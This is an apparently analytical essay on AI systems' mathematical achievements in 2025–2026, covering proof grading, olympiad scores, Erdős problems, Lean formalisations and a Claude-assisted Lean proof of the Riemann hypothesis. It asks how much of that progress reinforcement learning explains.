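Being able to write proofs seems to help models find faults in them. On 31 problems at the level of doctoral exams, Kong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between a model's success at proving and its success at rejecting wrong proofs. But the better provers also tended to reject more correct proofs, and the correlation between proving and overall grading skill was only 0.21. In the larger test, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a conventional omission. If people resemble models in this way, an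 expert who couldn't have found a proof is more likely to miss its faults.

Machine assistance can extend what experts can grade. When a model points to a suspected fault, the expert may need to check only one step or one counterexample, as DeepSeek's annotators did. This works better for rejecting a proof than for accepting it, because one confirmed fault is enough to reject a proof, while false alarms don't prove that no other fault exists. For a long proof that no expert can follow in full, Lean offers a firmer basis for acceptance, and the experts can concentrate on whether the definitions and the final statement have their intended meaning.

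## Evidence of performance beyond human level and what produced it

By late 2026, some machine-written proofs were too long for any expert to follow in full. Whether a system's work is "superhuman" depends on the comparison. The system may do in days what would take specialists years, outscore the best contestants on an exam, or prove something no person had proved. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, and reinforcement learning (RL) may matter more for some than for others.

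### Years of work in 11 days

The clearest case of superhuman speed is the translation of an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Anthropic's Claude completed the translation in 11 days with limited human guidance. People had expected it to take years.

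That is about 14 lines of Lean per second, day and night, so many copies of the model probably worked at once. Working faster in this way doesn't necessarily use less computing. A hundred copies running for 11 days use about as much as one copy running for three years.

Claude had to fill in the steps that a published proof leaves out, but people had already found the argument. A model could learn much of this skill from pretraining on mathematics and Lean code. RL with Lean as the checker would also be a natural way to teach it. Anthropic has not disclosed how much each contributed.

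### Olympiad scores reach the maximum

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, whereas AlphaProof had taken days on each problem a year earlier. The scores were high enough for gold medals, but five contestants had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

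Google DeepMind said it had trained its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, with new RL methods on data that included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It had also given the model access to a curated set of high-quality solutions and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. During the exam, the model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel.

The curated solutions sound like expert data used to prepare the model for RL, but Google didn't say who wrote them, how many there were or when the model used them. They were demonstrations if the model was trained to imitate them before RL, but closer to reference material if it only had access to them during the exam.

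OpenAI said less about its data and did not disclose which demonstrations came before RL, which problems the model practised on or how its proofs were scored during training. Alexander Wei, the researcher who announced OpenAI's IMO result, credited general-purpose RL and more computing at test time rather than methods designed for a narrow task. The model had no tools or internet access, and three former IMO medallists graded its proofs.

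In July 2026, the Chinese company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, entered its model dots-note-3.0 in the IMO. Chen describes it as the first AI model to earn a perfect score. Huawei announced the same score for its Celia system. The companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline. According to RedNote, the rules forbade human intervention and the IMO organisers graded the solutions. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each.

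The company statements that InternetUA quotes describe scores and test conditions but not training. The Nemotron system, whose developers published their full method, scored 30 points at the same olympiad. Much more is therefore publicly known about what produced a 30-point system than about what produced a 42-point one.

A model with a perfect score of 42 only ties the best contestants, because seven of the 666 people who took part in 2026 also got 42. The exam has no harder problems that could separate them from the models. A perfect score does show that the leading models improved since 2025. Perfect human scores were about as rare that year, so the 2026 problems were probably not much easier.

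The number of attempts also makes a large difference on an exam with only six problems. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.8 gets all six right 26% of the time. If the same model, with no further training, makes three independent attempts at each problem and a reliable judge picks the best, its chance of solving a given problem rises to 99.2% and its chance of a perfect score to 95%.

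The Putnam competition is better evidence of a model outscoring every contestant, because its top scores leave room for a higher one. On the 2024 problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 28 points more than the best contestant. But contestants have six hours for 12 problems, while the model wrote dozens of proofs for each problem and revised the best. Its lead therefore reflects both RL and this search.

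### AlphaProof Nexus and the value of a second agent

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that were still unsolved at his death, some famous and others almost untouched. AlphaProof Nexus, a system described in May 2026, resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. These solutions show that the system could settle questions without a known answer to imitate. They don't prove that it was better than the experts in those fields, who may not have tried hard to solve the same problems.

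The Nexus researchers compared a basic agent with an advanced one. In such agents, the program around the language model may decide how many attempts to make, when to call a proof checker and what to do with a failed proof. If both agents use the same model, problems and amount of computing, a difference in their results measures what the more elaborate program adds, not the effect of the model's training.

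To isolate RL, researchers would have to keep the program the same and change the model. A full comparison needs four runs.

| | Model before RL | Model after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | A | B |
| Advanced agent | C | D |

The difference between A and B shows what RL adds to a basic agent, and the difference between C and D shows what it adds to an advanced one. If RL helps the advanced agent much less, search can replace part of what RL teaches. Comparing two agents that both use a finished model gives only B and D.

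Success rates this low also make comparisons uncertain. Suppose the basic and advanced agents had different results on only five problems, and the advanced agent solved all five. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

Progress on open problems was very fast in the following months. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May. OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released hundreds of results at once in October, according to the same article. Williams puts the number of results at 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* report of 377.

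According to that report, most of the October results came from a single prompt. Expert guidance during the work therefore can't explain most of them, although people still chose the problems. The remaining possible explanations are the model's training, the computing it used and the program around it. A result from a single prompt doesn't show how much each contributed, because one prompt can start a very long computation with many parallel attempts.

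The Navier–Stokes solution depended more visibly on earlier work. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points to the human research that came before it. OpenAI's agents reached the solution in 88 hours, but that figure excludes the time it took to develop the ideas they started from.

Also in October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and that human experts had managed to understand the proof. Understanding a proof helps with attribution because experts can then compare its ideas with earlier work and judge which are new.

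### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except those at the negative even numbers. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard smooth estimate by not much more than the square root of x.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. It also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ....

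The proof passed all four tests in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day.

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
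4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Mathematicians outside Anthropic checked the proof themselves. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and finding that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems they depend on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had already obtained matching results on the day of the announcement.

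On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five theorems. The first version's length was therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the proof required, and the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem may be just as misleading.

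### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Lean establishes that the proof is correct, regardless of who or what found it. The best evidence of how Claude and Alpöge found it is Alpöge's account, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Its timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced, so the proof drew partly on the work of another company's model.

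The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis about function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge saw two useful ideas together in a simpler setting and guided the work to a similar situation where they might apply to the real problem.

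There they looked for a substitute for multiplicity in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X. When X is one million, the chain has a thousand lifts. Alpöge presents this as the most striking of dozens of such contributions and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof relies on, so Claude did much more than carry out a plan he had already worked out.

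Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician steered the work for months. Alpöge's account supports the claim that his guidance mattered, since he chose the direction and recognised the right setting. It doesn't show that the guidance was indispensable, because nobody has reported what the same model did without it.

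An earlier attempt comes close to such a comparison. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function while trying. The paper on that result, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

Both attempts therefore had a human guide, and only the one with Alpöge reached the full proof. His expertise may have made the difference, but by November there were also new published results to build on, and Anthropic may have used a stronger model or more computing power. The attempts differ in too many ways to attribute the success to any single difference.

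Human mathematics also entered through the model's training. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from *Quanta*, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Since the finished theorems rest only on Lean's axioms, the code had to include proofs of any results it used that were missing from Mathlib. Much of the original 17 million lines may therefore be Lean versions of known mathematics that the model could have learned in pretraining.

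It is still hard to tell how much of the rest is new. Rubinstein is writing a readable guide with the help of several AI models. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the proof's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves in full. Until people understand the whole argument, they can't reliably separate the steps Claude invented from those it recalled or adapted.

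### Other explanations for the results

RL is only one of several possible causes, and most of the achievements involved several of them at once.

| Result | Human guidance during the work | What checked the proof | Time or attempts | What the developer disclosed about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, IMO 2025 | General hints written in advance | Olympiad graders | Parallel reasoning within exam time | RL on reasoning and proofs, and access to curated solutions |
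| OpenAI, IMO 2025 | None | Former medallists | Long reasoning within exam time | General-purpose RL, but no details of the data |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, Putnam 2024 | None | Learned grader, then experts | 64 starting proofs and up to 16 rounds | Most of the method, but not the number of expert grades |
| Claude, Fermat's Last Theorem | Limited | Lean | 11 days | No details of the mathematical data or RL |
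| Alpöge and Claude, Riemann hypothesis | Extensive | Lean | About six weeks for the main steps | No details of the mathematical data or RL |

The table omits model size and pretraining because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the details for these models. Both probably matter a great deal, as they seem to have in DeepSeek's early RL runs. A company that trains a larger model on better mathematical text and then applies the same RL as before may see a jump in performance that RL did not cause.

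A proof checker such as Lean can let a model complete a long proof even if the model sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a proof needs one million separate pieces and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without a checker, about 1,000 pieces would be wrong, and the proof would almost certainly fail. If Lean rejects each wrong piece and the model tries again, the model needs only about 1,001,000 attempts to get every piece right.

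With a checker, even a much less reliable model could finish the project. At a 50% success rate per piece, it would need about two million attempts, twice the minimum. The reliability that RL adds to routine steps therefore matters less when Lean checks them, although it still saves computing. But Lean doesn't choose which lemma to try next, and a model could prove a million lemmas correctly without advancing the project. Choosing the right lemmas takes mathematical judgment, which could come from pretraining, from RL or from a person like Alpöge.

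Long computation can include learning, as it did in AlphaProof's test-time RL. If a developer reports only that a system "ran for three days", readers can't tell whether the model searched, learned or did both.

### How much credit RL can take

These achievements show that a system built on human mathematics can go beyond it. Claude could not have learned a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis from demonstrations, because people had not found one. This doesn't establish that RL supplied what was missing, since a model can learn familiar steps by imitation, combine them through a long search and use Lean to discard the failures. In this case, an expert also pointed Claude in a promising direction.

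The evidence that RL contributed to performance is stronger for competition results. OpenAI named RL as one of two main causes of its 2025 result, Google used it to train its model on proofs, and DeepSeekMath-V2, which beat every Putnam contestant, had been trained to write the kind of proof the contest requires. Because the training closely matched the test, a large effect from RL is plausible. But the developers' explanations are not enough to establish this. That would require comparing each model with its version before RL, using the same number of attempts and the same grading.

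For open problems, there is much less public evidence about what RL contributed. It probably contributed something, given how much it improved AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But it could have done anything from making familiar steps more reliable to producing the idea of the √X chain, and only the latter would clearly exceed human level. The evidence that an initial set of expert demonstrations made the result possible is even weaker. Google's curated solutions are the only such material that the three companies mentioned in connection with these results, and their role is unclear.

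Anthropic could test this if it has kept a version of the model from before RL. Researchers could start the earlier model and the finished one from the point where Alpöge had identified the right setting, and give both the same notes, Lean tools and amount of computing. The earlier model might need a few demonstrations to use the tools, and the finished model should then get the same ones. If only the finished model found the chain of theta lifts over repeated runs, that would be strong evidence for RL. If both found it about equally often, the idea was already within reach after pretraining.
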